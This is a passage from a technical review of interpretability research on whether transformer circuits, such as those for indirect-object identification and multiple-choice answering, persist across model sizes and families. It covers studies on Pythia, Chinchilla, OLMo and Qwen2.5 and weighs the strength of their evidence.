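Both totals sum absolute values, so effects in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose the name movers have a total direct effect of 1.5 on the logit difference, the copy suppression heads 0.6, and all other heads 0.7. The score for the last step would be 2.1 divided by 2.8, or 75%.

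| Heads expected | What they act on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover and copy suppression heads | the logits | above 70% |
| S-inhibition heads | the name movers | generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate token heads | the S-inhibition heads | generally above 50% |

Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads afresh at each checkpoint, so the scores could stay high even as individual heads joined or left the circuit. They calculated the scores for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out Pythia-70m because it never learns the task. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. None of the three scores shifted suddenly in any model, even when heads were changing roles.

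This is better evidence than a list of matching head types, because two of the three scores measure whether one kind of head acts on another. So the basic connections in the IOI circuit hold across models that differ in size by a factor of nearly 18. Sun and Toneva's comparison of activations in Pythia models of similar sizes supports the same conclusion.

The scores are easier to reach than they may look, however. At 50%, half of the influence on a step comes from heads that fit no expected type. The test for the earliest step was also loose, since a head counted as an induction or duplicate token head if its score for that behaviour was above average and its attention pattern looked right on inspection. The totals cover only attention heads, so they leave out any influence that passes through the MLP layers. The prompts were standard ones in which only one name is repeated. Nainani and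 colleagues used a different kind to cast doubt on the idea that GPT-2 Small simply crosses out the repeated name, so Pythia's three steps could stay in place at every size without that idea being true of any of the models.

One of the two notable exceptions to the general agreement is that Pythia-160m's circuit has no duplicate token heads, while the circuits of the larger models do. Pythia-160m is the smallest Pythia model that can do the task, so it is the natural choice for a study with limited compute. A researcher who studied only that model would have missed these heads.

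The other exception is the copy suppression heads. In GPT-2 Small, heads of this kind are the negative name movers, which hurt performance, but in Pythia they help. By the time they act, the model already tends to predict both names, and they suppress the one that has occurred more often, which is the wrong answer. They do this without relying on the S-inhibition heads. Pythia therefore has a second way to reach the answer, which is suppressing "John" rather than copying "Mary".

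GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m are about the same size, so this difference cannot be due to scale. The same kind of head does opposite things for the same task in the two model families, so a circuit that is consistent within Pythia may still be specific to it.

### Recurring head types are weaker evidence

Before this work, the main evidence that findings carry over to larger models concerned single types of attention head. Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of every size they studied. The Pythia results agree.

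Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found successor heads in large language models of different architectures and sizes. They also found a common set of "mod 10" features in how these heads represent their inputs. Arithmetic mod 10 keeps only the remainder after division by ten, so 3, 13 and 23 count as the same. Finding the same features in different models is more informative than finding heads with the same effect, since two heads could both turn "3" into "4" while representing numbers differently.

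Even so, a head type is only one part of a circuit. Finding successor heads in a model does not show which tasks use them, what feeds into them or how much they affect the answer. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads also have other functions, so the label does not establish what a head is doing on a particular prompt. Much can differ between models even when the head type is the same, as with the copy suppression heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia.

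A head of a given type is also easier to find in a larger model because there are more heads to search. Pythia-1.4b has 384 heads and Pythia-160m has 144, so the larger model has more chances to meet a criterion that requires at least one head to pass a threshold. Requiring the whole circuit to recur is stricter, because the right heads must also be connected in the right way and the connections must affect the output.

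There is some evidence of this stronger kind for induction heads. In their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 85% to 100% of the mechanism linking previous token heads to induction heads belonged to the core shared by a model's circuits for rare and common words. So for this simple two-step mechanism, the connection recurs along with the heads, at least in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Many of the connections that varied belonged to heads that attend diffusely or mostly to the start of the text.

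### Larger models have larger circuits

Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues averaged each circuit's component count over all checkpoints and correlated the average with model size.

| Task | Correlation between circuit size and model size |
|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.9 |
| IOI | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.6 |

They interpret this as more heads doing the same job in a larger model, rather than the extra heads dividing the work more finely. A researcher therefore has more heads to find in the larger model, and disabling any one of them may have less effect.

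The trend is less certain than the correlations suggest. Pythia has only six sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and with six data points a correlation must be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task meets that threshold. All four correlations have the same sign, which is some evidence for the trend, but the tasks share the same models and so are not independent tests. Circuit size also fluctuated considerably during training in some cases, with no clear pattern by task or model.

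Parameter count may not be the best predictor either. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for their copying task with ACDC, the method that corrupts connections one at a time. The last column gives the approximate number of connections, which is the share they kept multiplied by the size of the whole model.

| Model | Attention heads | Share of connections kept | Approximate number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
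| Pythia-70m | 48 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1b | 128 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

Pythia-1b has over six times as many parameters as Pythia-160m, but it has slightly fewer attention heads and a smaller circuit. On these figures, circuit size follows the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. The circuit makes up a smaller share of the model as the number of heads rises, even when the circuit itself grows.

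These numbers depend heavily on where the researcher stops pruning. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, and moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. The circuits they kept for the two largest models reproduced the full model's output less closely than the circuits for the smaller models did.

The method used to find a circuit also affects its size. When Bayat Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of connections as ACDC, its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Tigges and colleagues also used EAP-IG, but they added connections until their circuits reached 80% of the model's performance. A method that ranks connections badly needs more of them to reach that target, so if EAP-IG's rankings get worse as models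 grow, some of the growth in circuit size comes from the method. The path-patching scores for IOI do not have this problem, since they measure the effects of heads directly.

### From 2.8 billion parameters upwards

The study's two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, make extrapolation hardest. They broke the pattern on IOI by learning more slowly than the mid-sized models, and Tigges and colleagues did not examine their circuits. The slower learning might be unimportant, since both models end up doing the task well, but it might also mean that their circuits form differently. A limit on how fast heads can form would explain why learning stops speeding up as models get larger, but not why it would slow down.

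The models compared also share the same general architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether their results were specific to Pythia. They attributed this partly to a shortage of comparable model suites. They had excluded OLMo, another open family with published checkpoints, because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

Li and Subramani have since followed a newer member of that family, OLMo-2-1B, through ten checkpoints. It trained on about 4 trillion tokens, over 13 times as many as Pythia. They measured what share of a single prompt's circuit consisted of components found in the circuits of at least 95% of the task's prompts. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For IOI, it was 19% to 26% for the rest of the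 main training run.

The IOI circuit changed again in a short final phase of training on selected data. Before this phase, the model lost an extra 50% to 70% of its accuracy when the circuit was disabled, compared with disabling a random set of components of the same size. Afterwards, the extra loss was only 9% to 13%. These figures are rough because the model has just 272 components, so random removals also do a lot of damage. Li and Subramani also did not test whether the three steps of the algorithm survived. Still, the Pythia models stopped training at 300 billion tokens, partway through the period in which OLMo-2-1B changed most, and they had no such final phase. Their stability over training may not extend to models trained for longer and in several stages.

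The choice of tasks limits the conclusion most. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and the models from Pythia-160m upwards eventually perform about equally well on them. Training therefore puts little pressure on a larger model to replace a method that already works. They thought it "very possible" that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends. When only a large model can do a task, there is no small-model circuit to compare with, so the analysis has to start in the large model.

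## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the circuit behind multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, one of the company's language models, with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla is 25 times the size of the largest Pythia model in which Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits, and about 560 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The study tests whether the methods for finding circuits still work in a model this large. It can't show whether a particular circuit persists as models grow, because it has no small-model circuit for comparison.

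### A task the smaller models could not do

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each prompt lists four options labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. A model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, which needs no outside knowledge. Like IOI, this step involves finding the right item in the prompt and copying it.

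They tested three sizes of Chinchilla, scoring each model by the letter it preferred and then by the option text it preferred.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance (25%) when scored on the text of the answers but not when scored on their letters, which suggests that it had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its label. To check, the team wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as "Which of the following options corresponds to 'concent'?", where one of the options is "concent". Only the largest model did better than chance on these. The other two spread their probability evenly over the four letters. They had learned to answer with a letter but not which one, so they lacked the behaviour that a circuit study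 would explain.

In a footnote, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that answering multiple-choice questions may not require a very large model. They think the task itself may not be hard for a neural network to learn, but that such questions are probably rare in the training data.

Later results fit the footnote. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested four open models on questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four colours to choose from. Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion both scored 100%, while GPT-2 Small scored 6%. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions to follow Olmo 7B, an open model, through its training. The model's accuracy rose from near chance to near-perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, with no change in its size.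 However, these models were trained on different text from Chinchilla, and Lieberum and colleagues did not measure how much multiple-choice text Chinchilla's training data contained, so the footnote remains a plausible guess.

### Narrowing 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Together with the 80 MLP layers, that makes 5,200 components. Patching them one at a time would take 5,200 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model for every pair of prompts, and far more if each token position needed its own test. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

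1. They ran the model once on each of 128 prompts and calculated how much every component contributed directly to the logit of the right letter.
2. They ranked the components and kept the 45 that made up 80% of the total positive contribution.
3. They patched only those 45, first one at a time and then all together.

The calculation in the first step is called direct logit attribution. It works because the logits are a sum of the components' outputs, apart from a rescaling step in which Chinchilla divides the residual stream by its overall size (its root mean square, or RMS). If this number is held fixed at its value for the prompt, the sum is exact and each component's share is

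direct effect = W × f / RMS

Here f is the component's output at the final token, and W is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. One run gives f for every component. The result is close to what Wang and colleagues measured when they path-patched each head to the logits of GPT-2 Small, except that their method also let effects travel through later MLP layers.

To cancel any effect that the four letters share, as the logit difference does for two names, the team subtracted the average:

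net effect = direct effect on the right letter − average direct effect on A, B, C and D

If a head adds 0.9 to the logit of the right letter and 0.1 to each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and its net effect is 0.6. A head that adds 0.5 to all four has a net effect of 0. Subtracting the average therefore excludes components that make the model answer with any of the four letters rather than something else. The team found several of these while exploring but did not study them.

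Of the 45 components that remained, 32 were attention heads and 13 were MLP layers. They make up less than 1% of the model's components. (The 80% refers only to positive contributions; the team left out components that consistently lowered the right letter.)

The researchers took two questions with different correct letters and patched activations from one into the model's run on the other. When they patched all 45 components together, the model gave the correct letter for the question the activations came from, with most of its usual accuracy.

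This shows that the 45 components carry the answer, but not that they compute it. Earlier layers could have already selected an option, in which case the patched activations would just transmit that result. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that patching in this direction finds a cross-section of a circuit that the information has to pass through, not the whole circuit.

### What direct effects miss

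Head 18 of layer 24 (L24 H18) is the best example of a component whose influence passes mostly through other heads. Its direct effect was small, but patching it shifted the answer far more than expected from its rank.

Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find which earlier components changed the queries of the heads that attend to the right letter. Six heads stood out, and L24 H18 had the most consistent effect. Three of the six, including L24 H18, attend from the final token to the end of the right option's text, and they call these three heads content gatherers.

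L24 H18 had just enough direct effect to be among the 45, but the other two content gatherers probably did not make the list. Only two of the 32 heads on the list drew much information from anywhere other than the labels and the beginning and end of the prompt, and neither was one of those other content gatherers. A search that relied on direct effects alone would therefore have found the heads that produce the letter, but probably missed most of the heads that supply the information that determines which letter they produce.

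A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect, because later components may counteract it. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The team had no satisfying explanation, though they thought later layers might be reducing overconfident logits.

The total effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, and almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. The team could not explain this either, but suspected that backup behaviour, like that of the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, might distort the results of patching single components. They did not drop any components for having a low total effect. The 45 are therefore reasonable candidates, some of which may do very little in the intact model.

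### From the option's text to its letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by what they attend to from the final token. They found four main groups, without sharp boundaries between them:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option and raise the logit of that letter. One of them, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of any head.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one particular letter, whichever answer is right.
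- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Amplification heads come late in the model and attend to the last few tokens. The team suspected that they strengthen a signal that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLP layers were specialised too. They helped a lot when one or two particular letters were correct, but had little effect or even did harm when another letter was correct.

The correct letter heads interested the team most because they appear to follow a general rule. Surprisingly, they attend to the labels. A model could instead copy each label onto the text of its option and then read the letter off the right text, much as an induction head finds a marked word. Each label comes before its option's text, and a transformer can't look ahead, so nothing at the label's position can depend on that text. The heads must get the information about which option is right from somewhere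 else.

The content gatherers supply this information by reading from the end of the correct option's text and writing to the final token, where their output enters the queries of the correct letter heads. Those heads then attend to the matching label and copy the letter's identity, which a large, diffuse set of MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, has built up at the label's position.

The circuit resembles the IOI circuit only in outline, with content gatherers in place of the S-inhibition heads and correct letter heads in place of the name movers. S-inhibition heads steer attention away from a wrong answer, whereas content gatherers steer it towards the right one. Someone who knew the small model's circuit would still have had a good idea of what to look for.

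The account covers only the end of the process. The team did not find out how Chinchilla identifies the correct option's text or what determines where the content gatherers attend. They also left some connections in their circuit diagram untested, including the one from the correct letter heads to the amplification heads.

### Explaining what the heads respond to

The existing tools were good enough to locate the heads. Explaining what information they use was harder, and it succeeded only in part.

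The team started by simplifying the problem. How strongly a head attends to a label depends on the product of a query q and a key k. Each can be split into its average over many prompts, written q̄ and k̄, and the deviation from that average on the current prompt, δq and δk. The product then has four terms:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

Over 1,024 prompts, only the last term distinguished the right label from the wrong ones. The team then looked for the directions in which δq and δk varied most, and found that three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance. When they discarded the rest and patched in the resulting attention, the effect was the same as with the full queries and keys.

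In these three dimensions, the keys for the four labels form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the right answer's corner, though less cleanly. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

The compression makes the head much easier to study, but we learn little about how the head works from the fact that three dimensions are enough. The differences between any four clusters fit into three dimensions, so a head that distinguishes four labels needs no more than three, whatever feature it uses. The directions could represent the items' order (first to fourth), the letters A, B, C and D, or both.

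The team guessed that the heads look for the Nth item in a list. They tested this by changing the prompts and checking whether the three directions still worked.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
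| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

(Loss here measures how improbable the model finds the right label, and recovering it means restoring the model's confidence in that label.)

The heads seem to use both an item's position in the list and the identity of its letter. When random letters replaced A to D, the heads worked less well, which would not happen if they only counted items. But they did not fail altogether, as they would if they only recognised those four letters. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but lay closer to the average, so the match between them was weaker.

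A model may have no reason to separate an option's letter from its position. In the online discussion of the study, a team member pointed out that if the second option is always labelled B during training, training does not reward the model for distinguishing "look for B" from "look for the second choice".

Lieberum and colleagues had hoped to describe the heads as a short computer program. They wrote one in which the head gives each label an item number, finds the label whose number matches the right answer and copies its letter. They concede that its variable names are only approximately right, and they would not trust it to predict what happens with odd labels such as 1, 2, C and D. This is a serious gap, because predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs is one of the main reasons to study circuits.

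### Multiple choice in smaller open models

Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm. Several later studies, mostly of open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, suggest that the main steps are similar, though the details differ.

The best evidence concerns the order of the steps, in which the model finds the position of the right option and then fetches its letter. Mueller and colleagues tested this by patching between prompts that differ in both the position and the letter of the right option. Suppose the right answer is the third option, labelled C, in one prompt and the first option, labelled Q, in another. If a patch from the second prompt into the first transfers only the position, the model should answer A, the label of the first option there. If it transfers the letter, the model should answer Q. On school science questions, they found separate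 directions in the residual stream for position and letter. In the best layer, patching the position gave the predicted answer 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. Patching the letter did so 94% and 99% of the time.

They found the directions with a search trained to make the predictions come true. Lieberum and colleagues had avoided such methods because a search can settle on directions that fit the hypothesis without reflecting how the model normally works. A simpler experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues points to the same conclusion, though. In Olmo 7B Instruct, they replaced the whole residual stream at the last token with the one from another prompt, one layer at a time. When the two prompts differed in the position of the right answer, layer 24 of 32 was decisive, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. When only the labels differed, with numbers in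 place of letters, layer 29 was decisive. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

Heads like the content gatherers also seem to be common. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, examined 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found heads in all of them that pick out the right option, which they call select-and-copy heads. These heads typically attend from the last token to the line break after the right option, almost exactly where Chinchilla's content gatherers attend. Disabling all of them in Llama-3.1 8B reduced accuracy to nearly chance. Of the later studies, only this one covers both small models and models of Chinchilla's size. It did not test whether these heads act on the queries of other heads, as the content gatherers do, so it shows a match only in the type of head.

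In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) offer a reason why heads would attend to the end of an option. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, they found a direction in the residual stream at the line break after each option that marks whether that option is right. When they changed only this direction to match a prompt with a different answer, the logit of that answer moved 75% to 87% of the way to its normal value in Llama, and 38% to 45% in Qwen.

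They could also read the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. Studies that look only at the final token would miss this. But patching the directions they used to read the position had almost no effect until just before the answer, so there is no good evidence yet that the model uses the early information in that form.

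Other models also have trouble with unusual labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, when the labels were random letters, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbol in a late layer. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) describes heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also takes images, that attend to one option's label more than to the others. The size of the difference varies with the set of labels. Tulchinskii and colleagues say that the choice of symbols does not affect their select-and-copy heads. The findings are compatible because those heads mainly attend to the end of the option, not its label. In Chinchilla, too, the heads that attended to the labels were the ones that depended on which letters were used.

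Other details differ between models. In Olmo, the MLP layers raise all the answer letters together and the heads determine which one is selected, while many of Chinchilla's MLP layers favour particular letters. Chinchilla's three content gatherers are between a quarter and a third of the way up the model, whereas the most reliable select-and-copy heads in Llama-3.1 8B are in layers 12 to 21 of 32, roughly the middle third. Wong and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B represents the options mainly by their order in the list, but Qwen3-8B mixes order with the alphabet, somewhat as Chinchilla does.

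None of these differences can be attributed to size, because the models also come from different families and the researchers used different methods. The findings share a two-step description of the algorithm and a type of head. Someone starting on a new model would know to look for heads that read the end of the right option and for a later step that finds the letter, but would still have to find out which heads those are and how the model handles unfamiliar labels.

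### Months of manual work

The main obstacles in the Chinchilla study were manual work and software engineering, not computation. Nanda, a co-author, wrote when he posted the study on the forum LessWrong that the standard techniques "basically continued to work" at this scale, but he called the project a "many month manual slog" and described getting the software to run as a "massive infra pain". The team had written the first version of the software for small models and had to redesign it extensively for large ones, with help from the engineers who maintained DeepMind's models.

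Direct effects are quick to compute, but researchers then have to interpret them. Lieberum and colleagues inspected the attention patterns of 32 heads, grouped them, proposed explanations and designed altered prompts to test each one. They also chose the prompt carefully, ending it with an open bracket so that the model would put its probability on a single version of each letter instead of dividing it among tokens such as "A" with and without a space. They closely examined only one group of heads and only the last part of the circuit. They concluded that future work should automate as much of this process as possible.

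Some researchers are now trying to automate this work with language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that explain circuits. Most of its tasks are synthetic and use small models whose circuits are already known, so the explanations can be checked. It also includes a case study on arithmetic in a larger model, Llama-3-8B. The correct explanation isn't known for a model like that, so the evaluation relies on roles that people assigned to the heads by hand. Good results on the small models would not establish that agents can replace the kind of judgement the Chinchilla study needed.

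Nanda, by contrast, came away "mildly more optimistic" that work on small models is worthwhile, since nothing fundamental had broken at 70 billion parameters. He guessed that the features inside models are messy at every size, so researchers may as well study them in small models, where experiments are quick.

The study could not support the guess about messiness, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task. The later work gives the guess some support: models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also mix up position and letter, or start with the wrong set of letters. The later work also shows that his advice is practical for this task, because even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's size, can match simple answers to their letters.

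## Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared: model family against model size

The multiple-choice studies could not separate the effect of a model's size from that of its family. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Venkatesh concluded that the design of a model's attention layers is a better predictor than its parameter count of how many heads a circuit needs. That would be good news, since most leading models now use the design associated with smaller circuits.

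The counts differ sharply between the two families, but part of the gap comes from how Venkatesh counted heads, and other studies have not found the same concentration in every family with that design. *Architecture, Not Scale* is a preprint dated May 2026. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it on its website without naming a track, so it is unclear whether it appeared in the main conference or at a workshop.

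### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, every head has its own queries, keys and values. With d as the length of each query and key, head i computes

output(i) = softmax(Q(i) · K(i) / √d) × V(i)

The softmax part is the attention pattern, and V(i) is the information that the head can copy. In grouped-query attention (GQA), each head keeps its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values:

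output(i) = softmax(Q(i) · K(g) / √d) × V(g), where g is i / r rounded down

Here r is the number of query heads for each key-value head. GQA is designed to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing them between query heads shrinks that store by a factor of r.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1. The six heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because their queries differ. But they copy from the same values, so setting those values to zero disables all six heads, while in Pythia the same operation disables only one.

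### How many heads it takes to break a task

Venkatesh tested IOI, induction and factual recall. The induction prompts were random tokens in which a pair A B appears and A later appears again, so the model should predict B. The factual prompts came from a set of 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and ablated them in order, setting their values to zero, until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

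The factual test has two versions. One uses the facts the model gets right, and the other uses only the facts that all three models in its family get right.

| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
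| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

On all three tasks, every Qwen2.5 model needs fewer ablations than every Pythia model. Size has no consistent effect. On induction, for example, Qwen2.5-7B needs 6 ablations and Pythia-1.4b needs 22, although the Qwen model is five times as large.

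The factual results for Pythia are hard to interpret as circuits, though. Pythia-160m has only 144 heads, so a count of 135 means Venkatesh disabled nearly all of them. Earlier work that Venkatesh cites located factual associations mainly in MLP layers, which this test does not disable. The count for Pythia-6.9b is 4 or 93 depending on the facts tested, so the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of family. Venkatesh also gave Pythia sentences to complete but gave Qwen2.5 questions to answer.

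The three Pythia models had a weak baseline on IOI, with logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55 before any ablation. At 0.29, the right name is about a third more probable than the wrong one, and a fall of 0.23 counts as 80% damage. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured a logit difference of 4.00 in Pythia-1b on a different set of IOI prompts. Venkatesh's prompts may not have suited the Pythia models, in which case the counts of 2 to 5 are weak evidence about the circuit those models use when they do the task well.

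Pythia-160m did worse than random guessing on the induction task, and Venkatesh concluded that it has no measurable induction circuit. This is surprising because Bayat Makou and colleagues found working copying circuits in Pythia models with as few as 70 million parameters. Their prompts repeated three words before the blank rather than one token, which may have made the pattern easier to recognise.

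### One ablation removes six or seven query heads

The counts for the two families are in different units, because one ablation in Qwen2.5 silences a whole group of six or seven query heads. The five highest-scoring IOI "heads" in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to the same group, so they are one key-value head listed five times.

If we count query heads instead, the IOI result reverses. Qwen2.5 fails the task after losing six or seven heads, and Pythia after losing two to five. For induction at about 1.5 billion parameters, the six ablations in Qwen2.5 could silence between 6 query heads (if all six fall in one group) and 36 (if each falls in a different group), a range that includes Pythia's 22.

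The right unit to count depends on the question. Venkatesh's count suits the question of how few separate sets of values a researcher must remove to stop a behaviour. But Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 56 key-value heads, while Pythia-1.4b has 384, so each one in Qwen2.5 is a much larger part of the model. A researcher can also disable a single query head in a GQA model by zeroing its output after it has combined the shared values. Venkatesh's experiment therefore can't show that one query head produces the behaviour in Qwen2.5, only that the behaviour depends on at least one head in a group.

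Grouping does not fully explain the gap. Even multiplied by seven, Qwen2.5's count for factual recall is far below Pythia's 50 to 135 on the facts that each family shares. Another likely cause is the location of the top head.

### The head in layer 0

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the dominant IOI head is in layer 23, the last layer. In the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models it is in layer 0, the first. Head positions therefore do not transfer even within Qwen2.5. Pythia is more consistent, with its top head always between half and two-thirds of the way up (layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32).

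Venkatesh sees a similar shift in factual recall and calls it a phase transition, in which the circuit collapses to a single bottleneck above a certain model size. A simpler explanation is that the layer-0 head supplies something all later layers depend on, so removing the head damages the model in general.

A head in layer 0 can read only the tokens and their positions, because no earlier component has added anything to the residual stream. It could perform an early step in the IOI task, such as detecting that a name has occurred before, as some duplicate token heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small do. But it could not be the whole circuit, because at the last word of the prompt it cannot determine which name was repeated.

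The factual results suggest general damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same layer-0 head ranks first for both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks share one key-value head. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France involves no repeated names, so a head that both tasks need is unlikely to be specific to either. With that key-value head removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B answers 1.7% of the factual prompts correctly, the same as when Venkatesh removed every head in the layer.

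As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the model, which did no harm. This rules out the possibility that removing any head would break the task, but it does not test whether the layer-0 head is specific to the task. Testing that would require removing the same key-value head and measuring the model on unrelated tasks and ordinary text. Li and Subramani made a similar comparison when they disabled each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, such a comparison between IOI and factual recall would show no difference, because both circuits consist of the same single head.

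Disabling other heads in the same layer is a second useful control. Xu tried this in OLMo 1B, on a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Disabling five heads selected for the task, mostly in layer 0, lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. Disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average. So in at least one other model, much of the damage comes from disabling heads in the first layer, whichever ones are chosen.

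A third option is to replace the head's values with those from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros. The head would then still supply what the model uses on every prompt, and only the task-specific information would change.

General damage would also explain why the same head ranks first for both easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5, since a head that everything depends on will rank first in every test. In Pythia, the top head changes. Venkatesh considers this contrast the finding most relevant to safety, and argues that a monitoring tool built on a stable circuit like Qwen2.5's would behave consistently. But if everything depends on that head, watching it would reveal little about any particular behaviour.

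The evidence for an abrupt transition is also inconsistent. Venkatesh writes at one point that breaking factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B takes eight ablations, but the paper's table and another sentence in the same section give the number as one. If the table is right, the location of the heads changes with size but their number does not. Removing all of layer 0 reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 36%, compared with 97% and 93% for the two larger models.

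The induction result holds up best against this objection. For that result, Venkatesh ranked heads by how strongly they attend to the correct token, and the highest-ranked heads were in the middle and later layers.

### Other families with grouped-query attention

Because the comparison covers only two families, any difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia could explain why their results differ. Venkatesh acknowledges that they differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention design, and that the proper test would be training matched models with and without GQA. Without that test, we can still check whether other GQA models resemble Qwen2.5.

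Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models that all use grouped-query attention (GQA) in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, an ACL student research workshop paper. The models answered prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" with "Yes" or "No", and each was at least 98% accurate. The researchers swapped the two numbers to make the corrupted prompts and patched single query heads at the last token. A score of 1 would mean that patching one head fully restored the right answer.

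| Model | Layer of the strongest head | Its score | Score of the second-strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues concluded that a few heads carry the signal in Qwen, while many heads share it in Llama and Gemma. Their scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out from the rest more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. Gemma's result alone shows that GQA does not guarantee a concentrated circuit. Size could also play a part, since Gemma is the largest of the six models, and so could instruction tuning, which the Llama and Gemma models had.

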